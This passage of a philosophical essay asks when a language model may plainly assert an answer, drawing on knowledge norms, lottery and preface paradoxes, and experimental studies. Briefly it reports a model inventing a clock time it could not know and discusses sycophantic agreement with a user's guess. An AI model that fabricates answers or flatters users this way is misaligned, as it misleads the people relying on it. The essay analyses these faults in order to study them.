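Vollet notes that any view of knowledge that avoids scepticism has to allow for less than perfect reliability. You can know where you parked today even if you got it wrong once last year. The knowledge norm also sets a condition on each claim, not on the speaker's record, so a model's errors on other questions don't by themselves rule out asserting a given answer.

Answers that are each very likely to be true create a puzzle when we consider many of them together. Suppose a model gives 100 plain answers, each with a 98% chance of being true. On average, two will be false. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are true is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If they aren't independent, the average is still two, but the chance that all 100 are true could be anywhere from zero to 98%. It is zero if exactly two answers are always false, and 98% if the answers are always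 either all true or all false. Even an argument that uses only ten of these answers as premises, again with independent errors, has only an 82% chance that all its premises are true.

People who write books are in the same situation. In 1965 David Makinson described a writer who believes every statement in his book because he has researched each one. But readers found errors in his earlier books, so he also believes that this one contains some. Each belief seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. This is the preface paradox, named for the prefaces in which authors often admit that their books contain undetected errors.

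Hong (2023), in *Prefaces, Knowledge, and Questions*, constructs a version of the preface paradox that concerns knowledge. Xin writes a long book of things she thinks she knows, and God tells her that exactly one of them is false. Most philosophers accept some form of closure, the principle that we can extend our knowledge by deduction. If Xin knew every true statement in the book, and also knew that exactly one statement was false, she could work out by elimination which one it was. She can't, so if closure holds, she doesn't know all the true statements.

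The same reasoning applies to the model. Suppose a reliable source reports that exactly one of its 100 answers is false. If it knew the other 99, it could deduce which answer was wrong. One might reply that it knew them until it received this report. But the report is *good* news about each answer, since it raises the chance that the answer is true from 98% to 99%. Hong finds it hard to believe that evidence in favour of a claim could destroy someone's knowledge of it. (With only three claims at 99% each, the same report would lower the chance to two in three, and a loss of knowledge would be less surprising.)

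Hong concludes that Xin never knew all the true statements. He softens this by arguing that "knows" changes its meaning with the question under discussion. In a conversation about when a battle took place, we can truly say that Xin knows the answer, and we can say the same in a conversation about what is in her garden. But we could not truly say in any single conversation that she knows everything in the book. Combined with the knowledge norm, this view suits a chatbot rather well, because users typically ask one question at a time.

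Another way out is to reject closure. The model could then know each of many true answers without being in a position to know that they are all true together. But Benton, in *Lotteries and Prefaces*, points out that it would be bizarre to go through a book agreeing that the author knows each claim and then refuse to say that she knows them all. He also mentions that closure could be kept if she knows the whole conjunction but has misleading evidence that she doesn't. Kim, in *This paper surely contains some errors*, instead questions whether authors believe that their books contain mistakes. They tend to write that their books "surely" contain some or are "bound to", and Kim argues that these words don't commit them to believing outright that there are any.

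The paradox remains unsolved, but none of these proposals forbids an author to assert any individual claim. If they are roughly right, the model can still give each of the 100 answers plainly, even though at least one is probably wrong. But it would be improper to add "All of these answers are correct", because in our example that statement is 87% likely to be false.

### Lottery tickets and well-known dates

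The remaining question is whether each answer is more like a researched claim in a book or more like "My ticket lost." Both can be highly probable, but Benton remarks that we are willing to say an author knows any one of her claims, taken alone, and not that a ticket holder knows her ticket has lost. Probability can't explain the difference, because a lottery ticket is far more likely to lose than our model's answers are to be true.

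Suppose a model gives two true answers, each with 98% confidence. It says the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, a date that appears in many texts. It also says that a certain village has no railway station. Its training data never mentions the village, but 98% of villages of that size have no station.

The answer about the village is essentially a lottery belief. The evidence is purely statistical, and it is the same for every village of that size, including those that do have a station. Many philosophers think one or the other of these features explains why we don't know that a lottery ticket will lose. The answer about Hastings has neither feature. The texts give 1066 because the battle took place in 1066, and they would presumably give 1067 if it had taken place a year later.

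Several philosophers, among them Williamson and Duncan Pritchard, explain such contrasts with a condition called safety. *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that you know something only if you could not easily have believed it falsely. "Easily" refers to how little would have to change for you to be wrong, not to how probable the error is. Pritchard points out that a world in which your ticket wins is just like this one, except that a few coloured balls fall differently. Likewise, if the village had been slightly different, the model would have given the same answer and been wrong. For the model to be wrong about Hastings, a great many texts would have to be wrong too, or training would have to have garbled a date that they constantly repeat.

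However, a chatbot's model typically picks each token at random according to its probabilities. If "98% confidence" means that it answers 1066 in 98 runs out of 100 and gives another date in the other two, it could easily have given a false answer after all. As in a lottery, a different random number would have been enough, with no change to history or the texts. Developers can remove this source of luck by making the model always choose its most probable answer, or by sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. Neither method helps in the village case, because the model would then say "no" every time on the same weak grounds.

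The verdict also depends on how we describe the method that produced the answer. *How to play the lottery safely* states the safety condition in terms of nearby situations in which the subject forms the belief by the same method. The answer about Hastings is safe if the method is "reproducing a date that thousands of texts agree on", but not if it is "answering a question", because that method also produces false answers, such as invented birthdays, in nearby situations.

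Accounts based on reliability face the same problem of description, and the lottery is harder for them. On a simple version, knowledge is true belief produced by a process whose results are true often enough. Believing that one's ticket has lost is an extremely reliable process, so the account implies that holders of losing tickets know they have lost. If 98% is often enough, it also implies that the model has knowledge about the village. An account that separates the two answers has to add something to reliability.

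Safety accounts are also disputed. Zhao and Baumann (2020), in *Inductive Knowledge And Lotteries*, argue that current versions can't explain both why we lack knowledge about lotteries and why we have it in ordinary inductive cases. For example, if you drop a rubbish bag down a chute, you seem to know that it will soon be at the bottom, although bags occasionally snag. *Lotteries, Possible Worlds, and Probability* argues that appealing to nearby possibilities has no advantage here over appealing to probabilities. *How to play the lottery safely* keeps the safety condition but adds another, about whether the subject is aware of nearby ways of being wrong. So there is good reason to think that the answers about Hastings and the village differ, but no agreed theory explains why.

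Benton discusses David Lewis's view that when we say someone knows something, we set aside some ways they could be wrong. We can't set aside what is actually the case, or any possibility noticeably like it. In a lottery, one ticket actually wins, and any other ticket's winning would be just like it, so we can't say of any ticket that its owner knows it has lost. Suppose a user is told that two of a model's 100 answers are false, and all 100 are in the same assured tone. If she goes by tone, the possibility that 1066 is the wrong date for Hastings looks just like the two actual errors, and she can't say the model knows any of its answers. But if she considers the evidence behind each answer, a mistake about Hastings doesn't resemble the actual errors much.

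The comparison shows that a confidence threshold is a poor substitute for knowledge, because a threshold of 98% lets both answers through. To come closer to the norm, developers would also need to assess why the model is confident, for example by checking how many texts in the training data state the fact or whether the model has a source to consult. Those checks won't be perfect, since many texts can repeat the same mistake.

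### Does a model know anything?

All of this assumes that the model can know things. On the usual view, knowing something requires believing it, so a machine without beliefs would know nothing. If it could still make assertions, all of them would break the knowledge norm, even "Paris is the capital of France." On Greenberg's account, by contrast, none of them would be open to the criticism he describes, because a machine without beliefs can't act on faulty ones.

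Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, are not convinced by the simplest argument that models have beliefs, which is that they obviously know a lot. We can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, even though the snow knows nothing about it. A model might likewise carry information without believing any of it.

They then ask what would make an internal state a belief, even if we grant that it represents the world. They answer that a belief is defective if it is false. I can imagine that I am head chef at a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if I *believe* it, something has gone wrong. A base model's states don't have this feature, because a false representation that improved the model's predictions would be working as it should. But just as fine-tuning may give a model's sentences the function of describing the world,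 rewarding truthful answers may give its internal states the goal of being true, and then they can count as beliefs.

This is the most helpful argument on the question, because it explains why a base model and a finished chatbot might differ. But human raters can reward only what looks true to them, and they also reward concise or pleasant answers. It is hard to say whether a state selected for all these qualities has truth as its standard or something nearer to plausibility. In the village case, that difference might decide whether the model believes its answer or has merely produced a likely one.

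Researchers often talk about how confident a model is, which suggests that it has beliefs of varying strength, or credences. Hofweber and colleagues propose to read these off the model's next-token probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, hold that statements about a model's confidence are literal claims about the model. They think it is at least plausible that models have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, found that the models of that time could not represent probabilities coherently. This doesn't settle whether models have credences. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who is irrational, from a toaster, to which standards of rationality don't apply,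 and a model with incoherent probabilities could be like either one.

Another option is to drop the requirement of belief. *The Polite Liar* denies that models have beliefs or knowledge but still evaluates their answers as knowledge claims, based on whether the system had evidence for them. This works well as a design standard, since developers can check what data the model had access to. But it replaces the knowledge norm with a requirement of adequate evidence, which a false answer could satisfy.

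In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted several standard definitions of knowledge to language models and found that research on these models uses the idea inconsistently. So an engineer who says that a model "knows" a fact may not mean what Williamson means. The rest of the argument assumes only that a fine-tuned model can be in a state close enough to knowledge about Hastings, and that it isn't in such a state about the village.

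### When is a violation blameless?

Colin Radford imagined a quiz contestant, Albert, who is sure that he doesn't know when Queen Elizabeth I died. Pressed for an answer, he correctly says 1603, because he once learned the date. Radford thought that Albert knows the date without believing it. Philosophers who hold that knowing requires believing must say either that he doesn't know it or that he does believe it. If he does know it, he resembles a model that knows many things but can't tell which things it knows.

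Suppose that of our model's 100 answers, it knows 70, gets 28 right through educated guesses like the one about the village, and gets two wrong. A user checking the answers would find two mistakes, but the model has violated the knowledge norm 30 times, because a correct guess still isn't knowledge. An accuracy score therefore gives only the minimum number of violations.

Williamson excuses a speaker when her evidence makes it very probable that she *knows* what she says, and this test decides how many of the 30 are blameless. It isn't enough that the claim is very probably true. Your lottery ticket, for example, has almost certainly lost, but there is hardly any chance that you know it has. So the model's 98% confidence about the village doesn't excuse its claim, especially if some internal signal separates guesses based on general statistics from facts it has learned.

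An error is most clearly excusable when it resembles knowledge in every respect. If hundreds of respectable texts give the wrong year for a treaty, a model that repeats it is like the cat owner who hasn't heard about the burglary. It has a good but misleading reason to trust that particular answer.

Violations that the model can't distinguish from knowledge at all fall between these cases. If its signals are the same for all 100 answers, there is a 70% chance that it knows any given one. That is hardly "very probable", so the excuse is weak. If it knew 97 of the 100, the excuse would be much better. Blame therefore depends on what share of similar answers the model knows, which developers would have to estimate.

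In *AssertBench* (2025), most of the models tested held to their verdicts under pressure more often on facts they had misjudged when asked neutrally than on facts they had judged correctly. More encouragingly, most were also more likely to stand by a verdict if they had been confident in it at the start. The models included GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which are now old, so the finding is better read as a warning against using firmness to measure knowledge than as a description of current systems. Because firmness under pressure isn't evidence that a model knows something, it can't support an excuse for asserting what the model doesn't know.

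The fact that a language model must sometimes be wrong doesn't excuse it for asserting what it doesn't know. Perhaps any model that answers enough questions will get some of them wrong, but it could have declined to answer each one. The knowledge norm forbids some assertions and never requires any, so a model that says nothing can't violate it. Each violation is avoidable in this sense, even if a model that keeps answering is practically certain to commit some.

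If nothing distinguishes the 70 answers that the model knows from the other 30, the only sure way to prevent 30 violations is to withhold all 100 answers, including the 70 it was entitled to give. The norm gives no basis for judging whether that is worthwhile, because it does not count silence as a loss.

A model can break the knowledge norm even by declining to answer. "I don't know" is a declarative sentence, and a model that uses it sincerely is presumably asserting it. If the model does know the answer, as Albert did on Radford's view, the assertion is false and so breaks the norm. Such a model would do better to say "I can't tell whether I know." That is true for all 100 questions, and the model may even know it is true if it has good evidence about its own limits.

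## Do the justified-belief and reasonable-to-believe norms permit more?

The cat owner who hasn't heard about the burglary breaks the knowledge norm and needs an excuse, but doesn't break the justified-belief norm, because a justified belief can be false. If we assume for now that language models have beliefs, the same goes for a model that gives the wrong year for a treaty because hundreds of respectable texts do.

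Igor Douven defends a norm of this kind, which requires a claim to be rationally credible to the speaker. He has to explain why people ask "How do you know?", since the question seems to presuppose that speakers know what they assert. His answer, as Reuter and Brössel report it in *No Knowledge Required*, is that this is just our usual way of asking for reasons, and that we mention knowledge because people who are justified in believing something typically know it. Graham finds it telling that once a speaker has given excellent reasons, nobody asks again how she knows.

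All sides accept that other considerations can outweigh a norm of assertion, for example when a life is at stake. Jonathan Kvanvig (2011), in a chapter also called *Norms of Assertion*, argues that once we take proper account of this, Williamson's evidence for the knowledge norm favours a norm of justification instead.

Moore's sentence is still a problem for the weaker norms, but Graham mentions Peter van Elswyk's proposal that a plain declarative sentence contains a silent "I know". If so, Moore's sentence would contradict itself because of its meaning, and the contradiction would not be evidence about what speakers may assert.

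Lackey's reasonable-to-believe norm doesn't require belief, but it has two clauses: the claim must be reasonable for the speaker to believe, and she must assert it at least partly for that reason. The norms give different verdicts on four cases:

| What the speaker asserts | Knowledge norm | Justified-belief norm | Reasonable-to-believe norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong date that respectable texts repeat | Forbidden, but excusable | Permitted | Permitted |
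| The right time, read from a clock that has stopped | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| A well-supported theory that she doesn't believe | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| An invented birthday that happens to be right | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Both weaker norms permit more than the knowledge norm, but neither permits invention. Of our model's 100 answers, 30 broke the knowledge norm: two errors and 28 correct guesses from general statistics. If both errors come from respectable texts, the weaker norms allow them. Whether those norms also allow the 28 guesses depends on whether statistics alone can justify a belief.

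### Which rule do people apply?

Philosophers who reject the knowledge norm often find it obvious that a reasonable but false assertion breaks no rule. In 2013 John Turri tested whether other people agree, in an experiment that Graham describes. Participants read about Maria, a watch collector who keeps a detailed and extremely accurate inventory. A guest asks whether she owns a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory says she does. Some participants read that the inventory was right, others that this was one of the rare cases where it was wrong. When asked whether Maria should tell her guest that she has the watch, over 80% of those told the inventory was wrong said no, compared with 3% of the others. Turri concluded that the norm of assertion is factive, meaning it permits only true assertions.

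Critics replied that "should" is ambiguous. Suppose a friend moves your keys out of the drawer where you left them while you are out. In one sense you shouldn't look in the drawer when you get back, because the keys aren't there, but you would break no rule by looking. Reuter and Brössel use an example of this kind to suggest that participants may have meant only that Maria would fail to tell her guest the truth.

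Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, also doubted that such answers show what people think a speaker is entitled to assert. According to Graham, they repeated the experiment, and 180 of 202 participants said that Maria should not say she has the watch. They then asked these 180 people why. Half could pick any of three reasons, and 91% picked that she would fail in her intention to tell the truth, while 10% picked that she would violate the norms of conversation. The other half had to say whether she would also break a rule, and 64% said she wouldn't.

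Marsili and Wiegmann changed the story so that Maria had already answered, then asked what she should have said. Of 200 participants, 77.5% chose her false answer. Reuter and Brössel got a similar result by asking about permission. When the question used "should", about 69% of their participants said that Maria shouldn't claim to have the watch. When it used "permitted" and the story was in the past tense, nearly 77% said that she was permitted to.

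Defenders of a factive norm can say that these participants were excusing Maria, not judging that she had followed the rules. People do sometimes confuse the two. In another of Turri's experiments, a driver named Doreen breaks the speed limit because a mechanic's mistake has left her speedometer wrong. Only about half of the participants said she was doing anything incorrect, but over 90% agreed that she had broken a rule when they could say she did so inadvertently. Marsili and Wiegmann gave the same option to the 155 people who had sided with Maria, and 139 of them still said that she hadn't violated the rules of conversation. This is good evidence against the excuse explanation, although a later version with plainer wording found that 26% were excusing her.

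In *The norm of assertion*, Kneer tested knowledge as well as truth. In one experiment, 337 participants read about June, who tells a friend the time after looking at a station clock. If the clock had stopped and was wrong, 65% said that she should give the time it showed, and 85% said it was permitted or appropriate. If it had stopped but happened to be right, over 90% approved on either wording, although little more than a third thought she knew the time. This last result is a problem for the knowledge norm because the ambiguity of "should" doesn't explain it. In a second experiment, with 350 participants, judgments about whether an assertion was appropriate corresponded closely to judgments about whether the speaker was justified.

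Turri, in *Revisiting Norms of Assertion*, objects that Kneer's questions didn't match. Participants could answer the question about assertion with a simple yes or no, but for knowledge they had to choose between "really knows" and "merely believes", which makes people less willing to attribute knowledge. Turri gave 201 people one of Kneer's stories, in which Bob thinks that his friend Jill drives an American car, with matching options for both questions. When Jill had in fact switched to a German car, the results were as follows:

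| Answer options | Bob should say it | Bob knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ("should" or "should not"; "knows" or "doesn't know") | 93% | 60% |
| Contrasting ("actually should" or "only thinks he should"; "actually knows" or "only thinks he knows") | 22% | 2% |

Matching the options narrows the gap between assertion and knowledge, as Turri says, but doesn't close it. The table also raises a difficulty for both sides. With plain options, 93% of people said Bob *should* say something false, but fewer than 20% of participants in the original experiment said this about Maria. Both questions used "should", so the ambiguity of that word can't fully explain the difference. Something about the stories must matter too, but none of these papers establishes what.

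The largest of the studies, *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021), had 1,091 participants. In each country, between 75% and 83% said that Bob should make the false claim in his story. In another story, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate her flight leaves from, and he says gate 24. If he had found the flight on the departure list, at least 96% of participants in each country approved of his answer. If he only had a hunch, most participants still thought that he believed what he said, but between 2% and 12% approved, so sincerity wasn't enough for them.

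Turri (2021), in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, questions whether justification and truth are as separate as these studies assume. In an experiment with 399 participants, Turri asked whether Maria's evidence justified her in *thinking*, or in *saying*, that she had the watch. When the inventory was wrong, 71% said yes for thinking but only 40% for saying. When participants chose between "actually does justify" and "only seems to justify", only 10% answered that the evidence actually justified her in saying so. If people use "justified" in this way, a justified-belief norm permits fewer false answers than philosophers suppose. But the phrase "only seems to" makes it easy for participants to point out that the inventory misled her, and in Kneer's three countries the vast majority thought that Bob's false belief was justified.

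On balance, the evidence favours justified belief as the rule people apply when they judge whether a speaker was *permitted* to say something. Graham suggests that a good assertion requires knowledge, but a permissible one requires less. Turri defended a similar view in 2014 but later gave it up. On this view, an answer taken from a source that turns out to be wrong fails to achieve its purpose, but giving it breaks no rule.

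All these speakers are human. A European project led by Kneer is comparing norms of assertion for chatbots and for people, but HERA's project description, *NIHAI*, lists the resulting papers as still in preparation. It also reports that participants in one of the project's studies held AI systems and humans to different *moral* standards, so we can't assume that people would judge a chatbot as they judge Maria.

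### Asserting without believing

Lackey's main argument against requiring belief rests on what she calls selfless assertions, in which a speaker says what the evidence supports but doesn't believe it, for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Turri's *Selfless Assertions* retells her two best-known cases. Stella is a creationist who teaches ten-year-olds that humans evolved from ape-like ancestors, because she thinks a teacher should present what the evidence best supports. Sebastian is a paediatrician who has studied vaccines and knows that all the evidence shows no link with autism. His daughter is diagnosed with autism soon after a vaccination, and in his grief he loses his conviction. He realises that his doubt probably comes from the trauma, so when a patient's parents ask, he tells them, "There is no connection between vaccines and autism."

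Lackey thinks that Stella and Sebastian speak properly without believing what they say, so neither knowledge nor belief can be necessary. Turri wanted to find out whether people see them as unbelievers at all, and ran four experiments:

| Participants | Story | Said the speaker believes or knows it | Said the speaker should assert it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Sebastian; asked if he believes or knows it "at least on some level" | 89% | 84% |
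| 51 | Sebastian, without that phrase | 73% | 67% |
| 150 | Stella; some were asked if she "recognizes" it | 81% | 87% |
| 50 | Sebastian; the story states that he does not believe it | 80% (believes), 74% (knows) | 76% |

Most participants approved of the assertions but also thought the speakers believed what they said. Turri concludes that the cases support the knowledge norm and give little reason to adopt a norm that doesn't require belief.

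The results show that Lackey can't rely on the ordinary reading of her stories, but it is less clear that they show she is wrong about Sebastian. In the last experiment, most people attributed to him a belief that the story had just denied. The phrase "at least on some level" may have made this easier, since someone can half-believe something without being convinced. Turri explains the result by a strong tendency, already present in very young children, to assume that people believe what they say. But if participants inferred the belief from the assertion, their answers are poor evidence about whether a speaker can assert without believing.

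Participants may also have approved partly for moral reasons. In Stella's case, 82% thought it would be morally bad not to tell the children about evolution, and the worse they thought this would be, the more strongly they agreed that she should tell them.

Lackey's norm also permits some odd assertions. Robin, in the example from Zheng and colleagues, may have inspection results and many safe crossings as evidence that a glass skywalk is safe. She may also notice that she keeps stepping back and expecting the glass to give way, which is good evidence that she doesn't believe it is safe. Each half of "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it is" then has adequate support, so Lackey's norm allows her to assert the whole sentence. Whether it is rational for her to remain unconvinced is a separate question. People generally find such sentences defective, but *Moore perspective-taking* (Van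 Elswyk and Rubio-Fernández, 2026) found in six experiments with 600 participants that people judge them more acceptable than outright contradictions. That leaves some room for occasional acceptable cases, but it doesn't show that Robin's is one.

### Does a norm without belief suit a machine?

A norm that doesn't require belief seems well suited to language models, but whether it applies to them still depends partly on whether they can have beliefs. Lackey asks what it is reasonable *for the speaker* to believe, and Stella and Sebastian are people who can weigh evidence and form beliefs. A bookshelf can hold evidence for evolution, but it makes no sense to say that the bookshelf could reasonably believe in it. The same may be true of models if they can't have beliefs at all.

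Developers who want a design standard can ask instead what it would be reasonable for a person with exactly the model's evidence to believe. This version has a practical advantage over the justified-belief norm. Suppose a company appoints a new director after a model's training ends. When a user asks who runs the company, the model's internal probabilities are higher for the old name, but its search engine returns last week's announcement. If those probabilities are its beliefs, the justified-belief norm forbids it to give the new name until the probabilities change. Lackey's norm permits it to report what the evidence supports, as Stella does.

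Models are unlikely to have picked up Lackey's norm from human text. Most of the models Zheng and colleagues tested predicted that Robin would say what she believes, even against her evidence. The exception was the K2-Horizon family, whose predictions fitted a rule of justification just as well when the models reasoned first. A model's own answers might follow a different pattern, but these predictions give developers no reason to expect models to follow Lackey's norm without being trained to.

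### Whose justification counts?

Both norms require justification, which for a chatbot's answer could come from at least three sources: the model's internal signals of confidence, documents it has retrieved, and its developer's test results showing that the model is usually right.

Retrieved documents are the easiest to assess, because they serve as evidence in the same way as Maria's inventory or the airport departure list. If a good source contains a mistake that the model had no reason to suspect, an answer that repeats it is false but justified. But the source must support what the model says, so a real document that doesn't mention gate 24 justifies a claim about that gate no better than Carlos's hunch does.

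Internal confidence is a harder case, because a hunch can feel very strong. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker must be able to give her reasons. If she must, a confidence score alone won't justify an answer. If reliability is enough, the score can justify an answer, just as an experienced birdwatcher is justified in identifying a distant hawk even if she can't say how she recognized it. But the score must then separate true answers from false ones on that kind of question, and it can't justify answers where it does this poorly.

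The developer, rather than the model, has the test results. Suppose the airport has found that 95% of Carlos's answers about gates are correct, but hasn't told him. The figure gives a passenger who has seen it a reason to trust him, but it doesn't make his hunch any more reasonable, because he doesn't have that evidence. If the airport tells him, he gains some evidence, but only about his answers in general. The developer's evidence would count directly if the developer were making the assertion, as on the proxy view. Otherwise, it mainly helps show whether the model's sources and confidence scores deserve trust.

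### Does a known error rate defeat justification?

A defeater is information that takes away the justification a belief would otherwise have. If you learn that a thermometer is broken, for example, you can no longer rely on its reading. Every developer knows that its models make mistakes, and many chatbots display a warning about them. If that knowledge were a defeater, none of the models' plain answers would be justified.

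Reuter and Brössel raise a related worry that Maria may not be sufficiently justified, because in the original story she knows that her inventory isn't perfect but does nothing to rule out an error. Turri tested this with 210 participants by omitting the sentence about her knowledge for some of them, which made no significant difference. With or without it, about 93% said that Maria should claim to have the watch if the inventory was right, and about 19% if it was wrong. So knowing that a source is fallible doesn't seem to disqualify a speaker who relies on it, at least if the source is "extremely accurate", as Maria's was.

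General warnings seem to have little effect on how people judge chatbots either. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues had a chatbot give 508 participants information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about its uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. This is understandable, because a disclaimer that covers every answer doesn't help people tell which one to doubt. The experiment didn't measure whether participants thought the chatbot should have answered, so it doesn't show which norm people would apply.

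An error rate is a more serious problem for an answer when it is measured on answers of the same kind. A model might be wrong on 2% of all questions but on half of those about the birthdays of obscure people. The overall rate gives us almost no reason to doubt that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066, but the 50% rate defeats the justification for an answer about an obscure birthday, unless the model has better evidence, such as an obituary. How low the rate must be depends on how much confidence a plain answer requires, but we should at least measure it among answers that rest on similar evidence.

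Lottery tickets are a problem for both norms because the chance of error is tiny but the evidence is purely statistical. If near-certain odds justify you in believing that your ticket has lost, both norms allow you to say "It's a loser", which most philosophers find improper. Defenders of these weaker norms could reply that odds alone never justify outright belief. That would also forbid the model to say that a village has no railway station purely on the basis of statistics about similar villages. But these defenders would then have to explain what justification requires besides high probability, and defenders of the knowledge norm have no agreed answer to the corresponding question about knowledge. Defenders of the weaker norms could instead accept the flat statement about the ticket. Graham, like Benton, gives little weight to the intuition against it.

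*Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, a collection edited by Douven, discusses the Lockean thesis, which holds that it is rational to believe something outright exactly when it is rational to have confidence in it above some threshold short of certainty. The thesis conflicts with two other plausible principles: if it is rational to believe each of two things, it is rational to believe their conjunction, and it is never rational to believe a contradiction.

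In the earlier example, a model learns that exactly one of its 100 answers is wrong. With a 98% threshold for rational belief, it may rationally believe each answer, since each is 99% likely to be true. By combining these beliefs, it could rationally believe that all 100 answers are true, which it has just learned is false. The weaker norms therefore need much the same solution as the knowledge norm, such as giving up the principle about conjunctions.

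### Answering for the right reason

Lackey's second clause concerns why the speaker makes the assertion. If Sebastian's only reason for telling the parents that vaccines are safe were to end the appointment, his answer would still be well supported, but he would break the norm. The justified-belief norm raises a similar issue, since on most accounts a justified belief must be based on the evidence, not merely fit it.

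Critics often argue that chatbots' answers have no such connection to the evidence. In the best-known version of this charge, *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that the program is indifferent to whether its output is true. They use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, meaning speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it.

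*The Polite Liar* attributes this indifference to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model to produce the kind that raters prefer. Raters tend to like full, polished answers and to mark down admissions of ignorance. In October 2024, for example, a user asked a commercial model what time it was in Tokyo. The model had no clock but answered 3:47 p.m., then apologised and withdrew the answer when the user questioned it. Nothing the model had made 3:47 reasonable to believe, so its answer satisfied neither of Lackey's clauses.

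The essay goes too far when it claims that truth has no influence on what such training rewards. Raters often mark down the mistakes they notice, even if the model isn't penalized for the ones they miss. Some developers also reward accuracy more directly. Williams and Bayne mention models fine-tuned for correctness or groundedness, and a program can check the answer to a sum and reward it only if it is right.

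Even a model trained purely for approval might satisfy the second clause. The reward explains how the model got its habits, but Lackey's clause is about why it gives a particular answer. A school might keep Stella on because parents like her lessons, and she would still be teaching evolution because of the evidence. If users approve of correct dates, training for approval may produce a model that gives the date 1066 because that date appears in its training texts. Lackey requires only that the speaker assert the claim *partly* because it is reasonable to believe, so a speaker who also wants to please doesn't break the norm by that alone.

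The clause does exclude flattery, even when it is accurate. Suppose a user says she is fairly sure that the Battle of Hastings was in 1066, and the model agrees, but it would have agreed just as readily if she had said 1067. Its answer is true and supported by excellent evidence, but the evidence played no part in producing it.

Developers can test for this when the model works from a document. They can change the date in the document but not the user's message, then change the user's guess but not the document. If the answer changes with the document, the evidence is at least part of the reason for it. If the answer changes only with the user's guess, Lackey's norm forbids it, even when the guess is right.

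## How confident must a speaker be to answer plainly?

A norm that requires justification also needs a threshold for how much is enough. Most philosophers who write about assertion require strong justification. Mandelkern and Dorst require so little that a speaker may sometimes assert a claim she considers more likely false than true.

Mandelkern and Dorst's argument builds on a paper by John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre, who held that believing something, in the everyday sense, takes little confidence but that asserting it takes more. Mandelkern and Dorst agree about belief but deny that assertion takes more confidence. In one of their examples, a workplace lottery has 2,000 tickets. Claire bought 500 of them, and 1,500 colleagues bought one each. When someone asks Jill who she thinks is going to win, she says, "It'll be Claire. She bought 500 tickets!" Her confidence should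 be only 25%, but the answer sounds fine to Mandelkern and Dorst. They admit that some people who accept their other examples balk at this one.

They also look at how people elicit and report assertions. "Joe will win" is a normal reply to "What do you think will happen in the race?" If assertion required knowledge, asking for an opinion would be an odd way to elicit an assertion. When Liam says that John will bring Indian food for dinner, a listener can report that Liam *thinks* so, but can't conclude from the remark alone that he is sure.

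### Being right and being informative

Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food, a 25% chance of Chinese, 15% of Thai and 5% of Italian. He could avoid any risk of being wrong by saying that John will bring some kind of food, but that would help nobody. Mandelkern and Dorst propose that speakers want their answers to be true but also to narrow down the possibilities, and that the best balance depends on how much a mistake matters.

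A toy scoring scheme, which is not theirs, shows how this works. Liam gets one point for each cuisine that a true answer rules out, and a false answer costs him a penalty. His average scores would be:

| Liam's answer | Chance it is true | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 5 | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 55% | 1.65 | 1.20 | −0.60 | −7.35 |
| Indian or Chinese | 80% | 1.60 | 1.40 | 0.60 | −2.40 |
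| Anything but Italian | 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| Some kind of food | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the penalty rises, the best answer moves down the table, from the most specific to the emptiest.

The lottery example shows why 25% confidence can be enough. "Claire will lose" is 75% likely to be true, but it leaves 1,500 possible winners. "Claire will win" is a better answer to the question because it names one person, and she is 500 times as likely to win as anyone else. On this view, a plain answer requires no fixed level of confidence. The rule is to say the strongest thing you believe about the question. Under this rule, unlike under the knowledge norm, an uninformative reply is a failing.

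### What defenders of stronger norms say

Some defenders, including Benton and Turri, hold that predictions are a separate speech act with a weaker standard. Mandelkern and Dorst reply that the pattern also appears in claims about the past. After the polls close but before anyone has counted the votes, people say "Joe won" as freely as they said "Joe will win" the day before.

That is a fair reply, but in both cases everyone in the conversation knows that nobody can be sure yet, and Mandelkern and Dorst agree that this lowers the standard. Their examples are therefore a poor guide to questions such as when somebody was born. There, the listener assumes that the answer is on record and that a speaker who gives a date has some access to it.

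"I think Joe will win, but I don't know" sounds fine, while "Joe will win, but I don't know" does not. This is evidence against another objection, that "Joe will win" is short for "I think Joe will win" and is therefore a confident statement about the speaker's own opinion. If it were short for that, both sentences should sound fine.

Defenders of the knowledge norm also point out that we can ask almost any speaker "How do you know?" Mandelkern and Dorst find an exception. If Liam has said that he doesn't know what John will bring, and a friend presses him for what he thinks, he can answer, "He'll get Indian." It would then make no sense to ask him how he knows.

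The hardest evidence for them to explain is Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "Miriam lost, but I don't know that she lost." They observe that "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" sounds wrong too. If such oddities showed how confident a speaker must be to assert something, she would have to be certain enough to bet her life on it, and hardly anyone could say where the squash is in a supermarket. They suggest instead that a speaker must *act* as if she were absolutely certain while making an assertion, however confident she really is. They call this rule Epistemic Posturing and concede that they can't explain why it would exist.

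If they are right, a plain sentence presents its content the same way whether the speaker is 25% or 99% confident, so listeners need another way to tell how confident the speaker is. Jill gives them one by mentioning the 500 tickets, but a chatbot that answers a question with only a date gives no indication of its confidence.

### Standards that shift

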